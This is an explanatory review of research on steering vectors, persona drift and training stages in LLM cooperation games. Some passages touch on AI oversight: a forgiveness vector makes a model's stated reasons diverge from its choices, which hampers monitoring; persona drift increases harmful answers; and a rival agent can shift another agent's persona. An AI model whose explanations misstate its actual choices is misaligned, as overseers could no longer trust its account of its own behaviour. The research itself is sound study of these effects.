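Sun and Zhang built an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B, a smaller open model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as charitable giving and helping coworkers. Qwen answered each dilemma under five altruistic and five self-interested instructions. GPT-4.1-mini rated every answer for altruism from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang kept only the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the self-interested answer scored below 50.

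The steered model then played six one-round games. In the Dictator Game, it had $100 and decided how much to give to a player who had no say. In the Apology Game, it had already cost the other player $100 and chose how much to pay back. The other four were the ultimatum game, a trust game, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a fishing game in which the fish stock collapsed if the two players together took too much.

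Without steering, Qwen gave away $15 on average in the Dictator Game. At a steering strength of 3, it gave $55, more than an equal split. People give about 28% on average, according to a review cited in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Qwen also made higher offers in the Ultimatum and Apology Games and cooperated more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its stated reasons also changed. In the Dictator Game, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer at a strength of −3 and almost never at 3, while "kind" went from never appearing to appearing about once per answer.

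Steering against the altruism vector worked badly. The model became slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2, but at more negative strengths it started offering more money again in the Dictator and ultimatum games. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the reverse of altruism inside the model, so moving away from one doesn't lead to the other. This fits their measurements before steering, in which selfish instructions produced about the same projections onto the altruism vector as no instructions. Those measurements could also mean that Qwen was already selfish by default.

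Zhang and colleagues built a vector that could either increase or decrease cooperation in Llama-3.1-8B. To build it, they compared prompts for the Dictator Game that differed in one word, generous or selfish, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of more interpretable features. In a trust game that wasn't used to build the vector, the model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with positive steering and 2.8% with negative steering. The same steering hardly changed its answers to three numerical puzzles that didn't involve other people, so the vector wasn't just making every number bigger.

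The weak negative effect is therefore not general. The two teams used different models and ways of finding the vector, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. One remedy is to build a separate vector for each end of a trait, as *PERSONA* (2026) does for the Big Five.

### Sounding forgiving while sending less money

Sun and Zhang repeated the procedure for forgiveness and tested the vector in eight situations. In a trust game, for example, the partner had previously kept everything and either apologized or didn't. As the vector's strength increased, GPT-4.1-mini rated the model's answers as more forgiving in all the games.

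The model's choices often went the other way. At higher steering strengths, it acted less forgivingly in the trust games, in a game about paying to punish someone, and in a game about choosing a partner. In the trust games, the steered model talked at length about rebuilding confidence and then sent a cautious amount, around $30. Without steering, it was more inclined to sympathise with the partner's difficulties and point to the possible gains from investing.

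The altruism vector had a milder version of this problem. In the Apology Game, the ratings tripled as the strength rose from 0 to 5, but the payment rose by only 50%. In Ferraz's ultimatum game, responders' explanations changed while their choices mostly didn't. With the forgiveness vector, the two moved in opposite directions, which is worse for monitoring.

This may be because Sun and Zhang built the forgiveness vector from answers in which the model talked about forgiveness, so the vector may have captured a way of talking. Zhang and colleagues built theirs from prompts in which the model had to divide money, and that vector's effects on choices were more consistent. This explanation is a guess based on two studies, and Ong's agreeableness vector counts against it, because it increased forgiving moves even though it was built from prompts that involved no game.

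### A separate vector for expectations about others

An agent may defect for its own gain or because it predicts that its partner will defect. To separate these two causes, Sun and Zhang built another pair of vectors from instructions to be optimistic or pessimistic about how altruistic or forgiving other people are. They also reversed the games so that the model predicted how much the other player would give it, instead of deciding how much to give.

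The expectation vectors changed these predictions more than the original altruism and forgiveness vectors did, and more reliably in the intended direction. The two kinds of vector overlap but are at least partly distinct. In principle, a developer could make an agent generous without making it naive about its partners, which would deal with the exploitability Ong and colleagues found.

This only works if an agent acts on its predictions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tested that link in repeated games, a simplified form of poker, and a word-guessing game. The study pushed models' internal estimates of hidden facts about the game toward the truth and checked whether the models then played as they would have if they had known the facts. The estimates influenced the models' actions, but weakly and unreliably. Sun and Zhang tested only what the model predicted, so their experiment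 doesn't show whether a more suspicious agent would protect itself.

### Too much steering

Vectors stop working when applied too strongly. At high strengths, Sun and Zhang's model gave less varied answers, used grandiose language, occasionally switched between English and Chinese, and sometimes chose a move that didn't match its own reasoning. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours. They found that as steering gets stronger, a trait usually increases up to a moderate strength and then fades, while the text gets steadily less coherent. Over all their trials, steered answers averaged 49.3 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones. The steered average includes unreasonably strong settings, so it overstates the loss of coherence at a sensible strength.

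Steering can make a model's writing incoherent without lowering its scores on standard tests. Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B toward six personas and found that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed almost constant even after the models' ordinary writing had become incoherent. Steering just three attention heads, small components within one layer that carry information between tokens, worked much better. For Qwen, this gave the best balance between expressing the trait and staying coherent in 11 of 12 comparisons.

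Incoherence can go unnoticed in a two-move game, as in a multiple-choice test, because even a confused answer ends in one of the two moves. Ong and colleagues chose a steering factor of 3.5 to get the largest effect and reported no coherence scores. In one of their sample answers, a conscientious agent recommends always cooperating, even with an opponent that consistently defects. Against that opponent, cooperating brings 5 years in prison each round, compared with 3 for defecting. Some of the exploitability could therefore come from poor reasoning rather than kindness, though steering may not be the cause, since the unsteered model also misread the payoffs in its sample answer.

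Using language models as judges adds another problem. Sun and Zhang used GPT-4.1-mini to select the answers that defined each vector, rate the steered answers and extract the final choices. If that model wrongly classifies warm language as forgiveness, the error affects both the vector and its test. They acknowledge this circularity. Dollar amounts are more trustworthy than ratings here because they require much less interpretation.

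### Vectors compared with prompts

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, then used the answers to build vectors for the Big Five personality traits. The vectors were good at detecting traits. Steering with them reliably changed which statements the model picked from a list but had limited influence on open-ended writing, and other personality cues in the prompt easily overrode it. Choosing a move in a game is much more like picking from a list than open-ended writing, so steering is probably most effective in games.

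Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) argue in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* that earlier studies underrated vectors because they tried too few strengths. Blas and colleagues kept increasing the strength until the text stopped being fluent. With this method, mean-difference vectors brought out Big Five traits better than a standard personality prompt in 11 of 14 models, and a prompt combined with a vector beat both in 13 of 14. The researchers asked the models what they would do in everyday situations and scored the written replies. Given the forgiveness result, we can't infer much from those scores about what the same models would do with money at stake.

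### Five trait names and one change in behaviour

A vector is named after the prompts that produced it, but it may change something else. Yap (2026) tested this on Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*. The study used five traits that matter in an assistant that uses tools, none of them from the Big Five: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference. The agent worked on 50 tasks in which it could run code, search the web, handle files or ask the user for help. It did so under a baseline and 35 steered conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs.

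At a strength of 2, the autonomy vector reduced questions to the user from 1.04 per task to 0.12 and increased other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. At a strength of 5, the agent stopped using tools altogether. But all five vectors, including the deference vector, made the agent less likely to ask the user questions. Yap concludes that the five traits mostly reduce to a single axis, from deferring to the user to acting independently.

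The scores make these results look clearer than they are. Yap scored an agent as autonomous if it never asked the user anything, so an agent that did nothing also counted as autonomous. The persistence and risk vectors had the largest effects on that score, mainly because they stopped the agent from asking questions without getting it to do anything else. The deference score counted questions to the user, but the prompts defined deference as following instructions literally and not volunteering suggestions. An agent that follows instructions literally may well ask fewer questions.

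The autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors are better evidence for a shared axis because each clearly increased the number of other tool calls. But their side effects differed. Running code made up 48% of tool calls with the autonomy vector, while web searches made up 88% with the tool-use vector.

The five vectors were almost at right angles to one another but had similar effects, so the shared axis is in the agent's behaviour and not a single direction in its activations. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a random perpendicular direction to a working vector for formality, politeness or sentiment made almost no difference to the result. Many different vectors can therefore produce the same effect, so finding one that works doesn't show where in the model the trait is.

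Nobody has run Yap's comparison on cooperation, but Ong's results may have the same explanation. The agreeableness and conscientiousness vectors both reduced lying and total years served, as we'd expect if both mainly moved the model along the same axis, from ruthless to well-behaved. Evidence on whether Big Five vectors are independent is mixed. Frising and Balcells found little overlap between the vectors' directions, but Blas and colleagues found that pushing one trait also shifted others, in a pattern unlike the one in people.

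Combining vectors is uncertain for a similar reason. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a single vector for each pair of traits in three small models, using Jung's personality types instead of the Big Five. The two single-trait vectors together accounted for only part of each joint vector. So an agent given an agreeableness vector plus a caution vector may not behave like one given a single vector built from examples of people who are both agreeable and cautious.

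Yap also found that adding the autonomy vector while the model read the prompt had an effect, but adding it only while the model wrote its answer did not. Ong and colleagues got large effects by steering Mistral-Nemo at each generated token, so the difference may come from Qwen 3.5's unusual architecture, in which most layers carry forward a running summary of the text.

### How the default persona drifts

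An agent without a personality prompt or vector still has a persona, the helpful assistant that post-training produces. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) located this persona in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average over all roles from the activations of the model answering as itself. The model's position along the resulting direction measures how close it is to its default persona.

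This direction closely matches the main way the roles differ. The default assistant is at one extreme, near roles such as reviewer and consultant, while ghosts, hermits and bards are toward the other. When Lu and colleagues added the direction to base models, the models increasingly described themselves as therapists or consultants and as friendly, kind and helpful. Post-training therefore seems to build the assistant partly out of agreeable human characters already in the base model. That would fit the high agreeableness scores Sakai and colleagues got from released models.

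The models sometimes moved away from the assistant end. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the default in conversations about coding and writing, but moved far from it when the user was emotionally distressed or the topic was the nature of AI. A model's position depended mostly on the latest user message and much less on its previous position. In a negotiation between agents, the latest message comes from the rival agent, which could therefore have some influence over which persona it is dealing with.

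Drift makes harm more likely, though it isn't harmful in itself, since an angel is about as far from the assistant as a demon is. The further a role had moved the model from the default, the more often the model gave a harmful answer to the next question, with correlations between .39 and .52. To limit this, Lu and colleagues set a floor for the activations' component along the axis. Only when the component falls below the floor does the program add the axis direction, and it adds just enough to bring the component back up. With a floor of 5 and a component of 2, for instance, it adds 3. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts designed to elicit them, with no overall loss on four capability tests.

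Other work suggests that agents also drift in other situations. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), an earlier study found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. *ContextEcho* (2026) followed models through very long coding sessions, one with 9,643 steps, and found drift across 23 frontier models from 10 organisations, although the amount varied and one model hardly changed. So although a persona stays stable over 15 turns of coding, it may not over thousands. Condensing the conversation history, which agents do when it gets too long, didn't reliably undo the drift.

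None of these studies measured cooperation. Ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma may be too short for much drift, but an agent that bargains with other agents for weeks could end up treating them differently than it did in its developer's tests.

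## What inside a model tips it toward cooperating or defecting

Steering experiments show that researchers can push a model toward cooperation, but not what determines its choice without steering. To find out, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) studied the internals of the fine-tuned versions of four open models in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. Each model first played 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, with the usual payoffs and an instruction to maximize its own total.

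When the models had to answer with a single word, the three larger ones cooperated in every round of every run, while Llama-3-8B cooperated in about 2% of rounds. When the prompt asked them to reason step by step first, all four mostly defected, and Llama-3-70B almost never cooperated.

### Reading a provisional answer at each layer

A model normally converts only its last layer's activations into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to each earlier layer's activations, as if the model had stopped there. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos kept only the probabilities of "Cooperate" and "Defect" and rescaled them to add up to 1. For example, if a layer gives 0.02 to "Cooperate" and 0.03 to "Defect", the rescaled probability of "Cooperate" is 0.4. At the last layer, the rescaled probabilities are the model's actual preference between the two words.

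Lekeas and Stamatopoulos averaged the readings over 50 prompts, each describing 5 to 24 earlier rounds in which both players had always defected. In Llama-3-8B, the reading favoured defection through the first 24 of 32 layers. It then climbed to 0.95 for cooperation at the second-to-last layer and dropped to 0.39 at the last. They call the climb a cooperative override and the drop a correction. The two larger models they examined showed the same late climb but a smaller drop.

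| | Peak reading for cooperation | Final reading | Cooperation, one-word answers | Cooperation after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** | 0.95 | 0.39 | 2% | about 2% |
| **Llama-3-70B** | 0.97 | 0.82 | 100% | about 0% |
| **Qwen2.5-72B** | 0.97 | 0.59 | 100% | about 15% |

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos appear to make a mistake when they write that the final readings rank the models in the same order as their cooperation after reasoning. They measure play by its distance from mutual defection, so 0 means constant defection and 2 means constant cooperation. But in this one passage they treat Llama-3-70B's score of 0.00 after reasoning as full cooperation. The readings do fit the one-word answers, since the only model that ends below 0.5 is the one that defects. That makes sense because the lens reads the next token before the model has written any reasoning. Still, three models can't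 establish much of a pattern.

The lens may also misread the middle layers, because training prepares only the last layer's activations for conversion into words, and a middle layer may hold its information in another form. In later tests with neutral action labels, the shape of the curve depended on which label came first in the prompt, regardless of the payoffs or what the model did. The Prisoner's Dilemma prompt listed "Cooperate" first, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report no version with the order reversed.

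They also tried to trace the climb to particular attention heads. Switching off the five heads that attended most to the opponent's past moves changed the final reading by only 0.04, while switching off all 32 heads in one layer changed it by 0.22. The climb probably comes from many components at once, but five heads are a small sample.

### Setting one direction by hand

To find out whether they could control the choice, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos took a mean-difference vector from layer 22 and clamped it. Steering adds a fixed amount to the activations, whatever they were before. Clamping sets their component along the vector to a chosen value *c*:

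*h*′ = *h* + (*c* − *h*·*v*)*v*

Here *v* has length 1 and *h*·*v* is the projection. Suppose a layer has just two activations, (5, 5), and *v* is (0.6, 0.8). The projection is then 7. Clamping it to 2 subtracts five times *v* and leaves (2, 1), which has a projection of 2.

The researchers clamped only the last token of the prompt. As they raised *c* through 20 values from −30 to 30, the probability of cooperation rose at every step, from 0.000 to 0.925. The model's continuations stayed fluent, though the printed samples are only eight tokens long. Ordinary steering with the same vector, applied at three layers and every token, also moved the choice in both directions. However, this steering visibly damaged the text at a strength of 10 and reduced it to repetition at 20.

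The controls make this result less impressive. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos extracted the vector again from three new sets of prompts and tested three random directions. Without clamping, the probability of cooperation was about 0.39.

| Direction clamped | Cooperation at *c* = −30 | Cooperation at *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **Original vector** | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| **Three re-extracted vectors** | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.08 to 0.51 |
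| **First random direction** | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| **Second random direction** | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| **Third random direction** | 0.86 | 0.04 |

Because the re-extracted vectors barely raise cooperation and the random ones behave erratically, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the original vector is special. But the sign of a random direction is arbitrary, and reversing the third one would give a vector that takes the model from 0.04 to 0.86, almost the full range of the original. They report only the two end points for the controls, so we don't know whether the choice moves as smoothly in between. Perhaps clamping at 30 is a large enough disturbance to change the choice along many directions.

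The re-extracted vectors were nearly identical to one another but almost perpendicular to the original, so another team using the same method would probably not find the vector that worked best.

The vector also probably does not represent cooperation in general. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested it in the Stag Hunt, where two players get 4 each if they hunt a stag together, a player who hunts the stag alone gets nothing, and a player who hunts a hare always gets 3. Hunting the stag is the cooperative choice, but adding the vector moved the model toward the hare. They reasonably cite this as evidence that the vector encodes more than the word "Defect", but it also means that a vector that increased cooperation in one game reduced it in another. In two further games, the vector did not reliably control the model's behavior.

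They suggest that their mechanism explains why Sun and Zhang found it easier to steer toward altruism than away from it, since a positive push amplifies an active process while a negative one can only suppress it. Their own steering results show the opposite pattern. Steering at a strength of −5 raised the probability of defection from 0.61 to 0.995, while a strength of 5 raised the probability of cooperation only from 0.39 to 0.51.

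### The climb was already in the base model

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos cite earlier work that attributed an OpenAI model's cooperation to RLHF. In Llama-3-8B, however, the lean toward "Cooperate" came from pretraining, and post-training restrained it. The base model's reading passed 0.60 by layer 13, peaked near 0.99 a few layers before the end and never dropped. If post-training had created the lean, the base model's reading should have climbed less or not at all.

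Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest that the model absorbed the lean from human text, which is mostly cooperative in tone. A more mundane explanation is that a base model continues text, and "Cooperate" may be the likelier continuation because it is more common or comes first in the list. The comparison also used an older set of prompts, so its exact numbers don't match those in the first table, and the researchers didn't have the base model play the game. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) provide some support from actual play in *Coopshift*, where, across seven families of small open models, base versions cooperated more on average than fine-tuned ones when agents could see forty past rounds.

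### The effect depends on two words

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then changed the wording of the game step by step. The original prompt named the Prisoner's Dilemma and stated that mutual defection is its Nash equilibrium. They removed that statement and then the name. Next, they changed every payoff *x* to 2*x* + 1, which leaves the incentives the same. Finally, they replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square". The table gives the first player's cooperation rate with one-word answers.

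| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original prompt** | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **No equilibrium statement** | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| **No name** | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Payoffs rescaled** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| **Circle and Square** | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

For the larger models, only the last change, to neutral labels, made much difference. It reduced their cooperation from nearly 100% to around 50%, roughly what choosing at random would produce.

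The lens readings also changed with neutral labels. Llama-3-8B's probability of cooperating showed no late rise and ended at 0.15, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 whenever the labels were "Cooperate" and "Defect". The history of constant defection was the same, so the two words alone more than doubled the final probability.

Llama-3-8B's behaviour in the actual game is harder to explain. Its defection seems to depend on recognising a famous game, since it cooperated far more without the name. But its lens curve hardly changed across the first four versions, while its cooperation rate ranged from 2% to 100%, so the final reading can't explain the model's play by itself. One reason may be that the lens prompts all described constant defection, while the games produced their own histories. The lens prompts also left out the models' usual chat formatting.

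As a broader test, the researchers generated 48 two-player games with random payoffs and neutral labels. Six were social dilemmas. In these, the three larger models cooperated between 0 and 39% of the time, with Qwen2.5-72B never above 1%. Llama-3-8B cooperated 95% of the time in one dilemma and 31% in another, but almost never in the other four. Qwen2.5-72B played close to an equilibrium in 42% of the 48 games, Qwen2.5-32B in 17%, Llama-3-8B in 8% and Llama-3-70B in none. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that "a word-triggered circuit rather than missing competence" keeps large models from equilibrium play. The circuit has decent support, but ruling out missing competence doesn't fit these results, since most of the models rarely came close to an equilibrium even without the trigger words.

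### What this means for other experiments

Many experiments on personality, including Sakai's, use these two words as labels, so some of the cooperation in them could be a response to the labels regardless of the personality prompt. Comparisons between personality conditions are more reliable than the absolute rates because every condition used the same labels. Repeating Sakai's experiment with neutral labels would show how much of the agreeableness effect depends on the wording.

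Other wordings can be even more loaded. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) includes a Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs in which the player must either cooperate fairly or "exploit the other person for personal gain". Running the same game under several descriptions is a sensible precaution. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) does this with plain, moralised and risk-based descriptions.

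Wording also affects models beyond these four. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) reports that in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, adding explicit payoffs to realistic scenarios made 14 models choose the Nash equilibrium 7.7 percentage points more often on average, and the option with the best total outcome 10.6 points less often. The vast majority of models defected when given the payoffs of 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas without a story.

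Cooperation doesn't depend on the word "Cooperate" in every model. Affonso used randomised neutral labels such as "Option J" and "Option F", and Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 71.5% of the time. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos intervened in only one model, Llama-3-8B, which is also the one that defected in the named game. Their label test is good evidence about four fairly old open models and a good reason to check the wording elsewhere, but it doesn't show that newer models cooperate for the same reason.

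### Splitting activations into features

A mean-difference vector may combine several things that happened to differ between two sets of answers. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that researchers train on another model's activations, and it has two parts. The encoder turns a layer's activations *h* into a long list of feature strengths *z*, nearly all of them zero. The decoder gives each feature its own direction *d* and rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum:

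*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

Training rewards accurate reconstruction with only a few features active for each token. As a result, a feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as talk of fairness. Researchers, or another language model, label each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

Enthusiasm for the method has faded since 2024, partly because steering with these features often worked poorly. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) attributes some of the poor results to bad labels. With a different labelling method, steering with features performed about as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning. Steering with a feature labelled "altruism" may therefore fail because the label is wrong.

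### Altruism features in Llama-3.1-8B

To choose features without relying on their names, Zhang and colleagues took the difference in activations between their generous and selfish Dictator Game prompts and measured how far it pointed along each feature's direction. They repeated this with eight variations, which changed the amount of money or used synonyms such as "prosocial" and "egoistic", to exclude features that depended on one phrasing. They kept the 2,048 features with the strongest consistent link to the difference, about 0.024% of the total. These were most common in the middle layers, especially around layer 20 of 32.

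The model gave away 49.1% of the money under the generous prompt and 22.1% under the selfish one. With neither word in the prompt, it gave away 46.4%, almost as much as under the generous prompt.

To test whether the features caused the difference, Zhang and colleagues gave the model the generous prompt but set selected features to the strengths recorded under the selfish prompt, and then did the reverse. They had sorted some of the features by the tasks that activated them. Swapping the strengths of 328 features that were relatively more active on multi-step reasoning problems cut giving by 10.3 percentage points. Swapping those of 327 features that were more active on quick judgements, such as whether a film review is positive, cut it by only 1.0 point, close to the 0.6 points for a random selection of the unsorted features.

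The reasoning features thus account for a little under 40% of the gap between the two prompts. Features linked to emotional words had little effect, so the model's generosity in this game probably depends more on working out a split than on warm language. That may help explain why Sun and Zhang's forgiveness vector could change how the model talked without making its choices more forgiving.

The feature names may also be misleading. Zhang and colleagues classed a feature as fairness-related if it promoted words such as "equal" and "split", but also "half", "50" or "middle". They classed features that promoted "zero" or "small" as self-interested. Some of these features could represent particular numbers rather than motives. The steering vector they built from the features carried over to a trust game and barely changed answers to unrelated numerical puzzles. This makes a purely numerical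 explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out for individual features.

### Does steering by features give finer control than prompting?

Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, compared the two methods in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features at layer 50 of 80 and strengthened the features whose labels matched a trait. They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that find the direction in the activations separating two kinds of choice, and steered the model along those directions. Each condition had 40 agents.

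The clearest test was a lottery in which the model chose between 50 tokens for certain and a 50% chance of a larger prize. A risk-neutral player switches to the gamble when the prize exceeds 100 tokens. Without intervention, the model switched at about 125. Describing the agent as "barely" risk-taking in the prompt changed nothing, while "slightly" risk-taking lowered the switching point to 20 or 25. When two risk-related features were increased moderately, the agents started switching at around 75, and a stronger increase lowered this to 65 or 70. Probes gave more precise control, placing the switching point anywhere from about 30 to 200 with an average error of about 2 tokens.

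Steering controlled risk-taking much more finely than prompting with worked examples did. When Fan and colleagues varied the share of examples that showed the player taking the gamble, from none to all, the switching point stayed between 97 and 101.

For altruism, using probes to change the model's activations had little advantage over prompting. Fan and colleagues tested this in the ultimatum game by varying the offer out of 100 tokens. The unmodified model started accepting at about 30. Changing the share of accepting examples in the prompt, each with written reasoning, moved this threshold in steps between roughly 10 and 40. Probes moved it between 30 and 60. The two ranges are about equally wide, and a prompt is much easier to use because it doesn't require access to the activations.

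Accepting a low offer is a poor measure of altruism because selfish responders also have a reason to accept, as in Ferraz's version of the game. The altruism probe was trained on accepted and rejected offers, so it may represent willingness to accept rather than altruism. Fan and colleagues also tested agents one at a time, with no partner who could respond to a change in behaviour. Fine control over a threshold in that setting may not carry over to a repeated game, where an agent's next choice depends on how its partner responded to the last one.

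## Base, fine-tuned and preference-tuned models compared

Some developers of open models publish a checkpoint, or saved copy, of the model from each stage of training. Researchers can have the base, supervised fine-tuned (SFT) and preference-tuned checkpoints play the same games to see at which stage cooperation changes. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that base Llama-3-8B leaned toward "Cooperate" even more strongly than its fine-tuned version, but this result comes from one model, and the base version did not play the games.

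### What preference tuning rewards

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal of RLHF as a formula. If *r* is the reward that the model of people's judgements gives to an answer, training looks for the language model *π* that makes this quantity as large as possible:

average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* × KL(*π*, *π*₀)

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is an answer written by *π*, and *π*₀ is the model after SFT. The KL term measures how far *π*'s probabilities have moved from those of *π*₀, and *β* sets the size of the penalty for moving. The penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kind on which the reward is accurate.

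DPO pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. For each pair of answers, with *y*₁ the preferred one and *y*₂ the rejected one, training minimises

−log σ( *β* log[*π*(*y*₁)/*π*₀(*y*₁)] − *β* log[*π*(*y*₂)/*π*₀(*y*₂)] )

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start *π* equals *π*₀, both logarithms inside the brackets are zero, and the loss is 0.69. If *β* is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer while halving that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63.

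Both formulas score one answer to one prompt, with no second player and no next round. Suppose the prompt describes round 12 of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the partner has just defected. In one answer, the agent defects to protect its points, and in the other, it cooperates to give the partner another chance. A rater could reasonably prefer either, because the better choice depends on how the partner plays from round 13 onward, which the rater never sees.

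The penalty probably doesn't help much either, since it is computed on the training prompts. If few of those prompts contain long game records, the penalty does little to keep the model close to *π*₀ on such records. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment control, summarization and single-turn dialogue, which are all tasks completed in a single response. Preference tuning can still change how a model plays a long game, but the training doesn't measure whether the change is an improvement.

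### The view that RLHF made models cooperative

Early results fit the common view that preference tuning makes models cooperative. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama2, Llama3 and GPT-3.5 play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against opponents that defected at random. All three cooperated at least as much as a typical person, and Llama2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more. Those two were especially forgiving when the opponent defected in fewer than 30% of rounds.

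Several later papers point to fine-tuning as the cause. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), agents told to be greedy or selfless did not fully play those roles in simulated ultimatum games, and the paper's hypothesis is that cooperative fine-tuning limited how far they could do so. Affonso attributes the shared strategic competence of 25 released models to pretraining, and their differences in cooperation mainly to each developer's training pipeline. Both studies used finished models, so neither could isolate the effect of any one training stage.

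In *M-CARE*, Jeong (2026) lists cooperation as a tendency that comes from RLHF but concludes that RLHF isn't its only source. Pairs of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents cooperated with each other in about 95% of rounds, and pairs of Claude Sonnet agents in all of them. So did pairs of Mistral 7B and EXAONE 3.5 8B, two small open models, while two copies of Llama 3.1 8B both cooperated in only 53% of rounds. This evidence is weak because the small models may have had some preference tuning too. Jeong says the right test is to compare base and fine-tuned versions of the same model.

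### Seven model families at three stages

Liu and colleagues ran that test in their CoopShift experiment. They used 21 checkpoints, three from each of seven families of open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They call the third checkpoint in each family "aligned". It is a DPO model in four families and an RLHF model in two. In the seventh, DeepSeekMath, it is a mathematics model trained with a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, so "aligned" doesn't always mean preference-tuned.

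The models played seven games with 84 payoff settings in total. These included a public goods game and a trust game. In the common-pool game, players choose how much of a shared resource to take. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone benefits if at least one player pays a cost. In the assurance game, which resembles the Stag Hunt, joining a project pays off only if enough others join. In the traveler's dilemma, players name an amount of money and the lower bidder gets a bonus.

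The remaining game, the donation game, is a Prisoner's Dilemma for three players. In one version, each player starts with 2 points and can give up 0.6 so that each of the other two receives 0.6. Each player ends with 2.6 points if all three donate and 2 if nobody does. A player who keeps everything while the other two donate ends with 3.2.

All the players in a game were copies of the same checkpoint. They played for 200 rounds and saw either the last two rounds or the last forty. The prompt stated a 99% chance of another round and asked each player to maximise its long-run points. Before each move, the model wrote a short rationale. With forty rounds visible, the average cooperation rates across the seven families were:

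| | Base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| **Common pool** | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| **Donation** | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| **Volunteer's dilemma** | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| **Assurance** | 87% | 76% | 78% |

These averages contradict the common view. The post-trained models cooperate less than the base models in all five of these games and in the trust game, and most of the drop happens at SFT, before preference tuning. In the public goods and donation games, the lower contributions also reduce the points the group earns. The post-trained models cooperate more in the traveler's dilemma, where the cooperative choice is to name a high amount. On average, they name amounts more than 60% of the way up the allowed range, compared with about 40% for the base models.

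### Is base-model cooperation a disposition?

Base models' cooperation rates changed little when the payoffs changed, whereas a player with a cooperative disposition should respond at least somewhat. Liu and colleagues varied the donation game so that each point a player gave up gave the others a total of between 2.4 and 1.1 points, and the base models' average donation rate stayed between 53 and 54%. In the public goods game, halving the return on contributions lowered the base models' rate by about 3 percentage points, compared with about 10 for both post-trained stages. In the assurance game, reducing the reward for success did not change the base models' rate on average, but it lowered the aligned models' rate by 12 percentage points.

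The averages also combine models that behave very differently. Each cell below gives the rates for the base, SFT and aligned checkpoints, in that order, again with forty rounds visible.

| Family | Public goods | Donation |
|---|---|---|
| **SmolLM2** | 100%, 38%, 36% | 100%, 10%, 5% |
| **DeepSeekMath** | 99%, 36%, 4% | 96%, 9%, 4% |
| **Llama 3.1 / Tülu 3** | 98%, 38%, 30% | 89%, 14%, 6% |
| **Mistral / Zephyr** | 48%, 54%, 89% | 48%, 27%, 15% |
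| **InternLM2** | 37%, 39%, 46% | 42%, 31%, 35% |
| **Qwen3 / Nemotron-Cascade** | 16%, 53%, 41% | 1%, 4%, 3% |
| **OLMo-3** | 10%, 7%, 13% | 2%, 0%, 1% |

The 54% donation rate for base models combines three models that almost always donate, two that donate a little less than half the time and two that almost never donate. Base Mistral's 48% rate hardly changes with the payoffs in either game, as we'd expect if the model were choosing at random.

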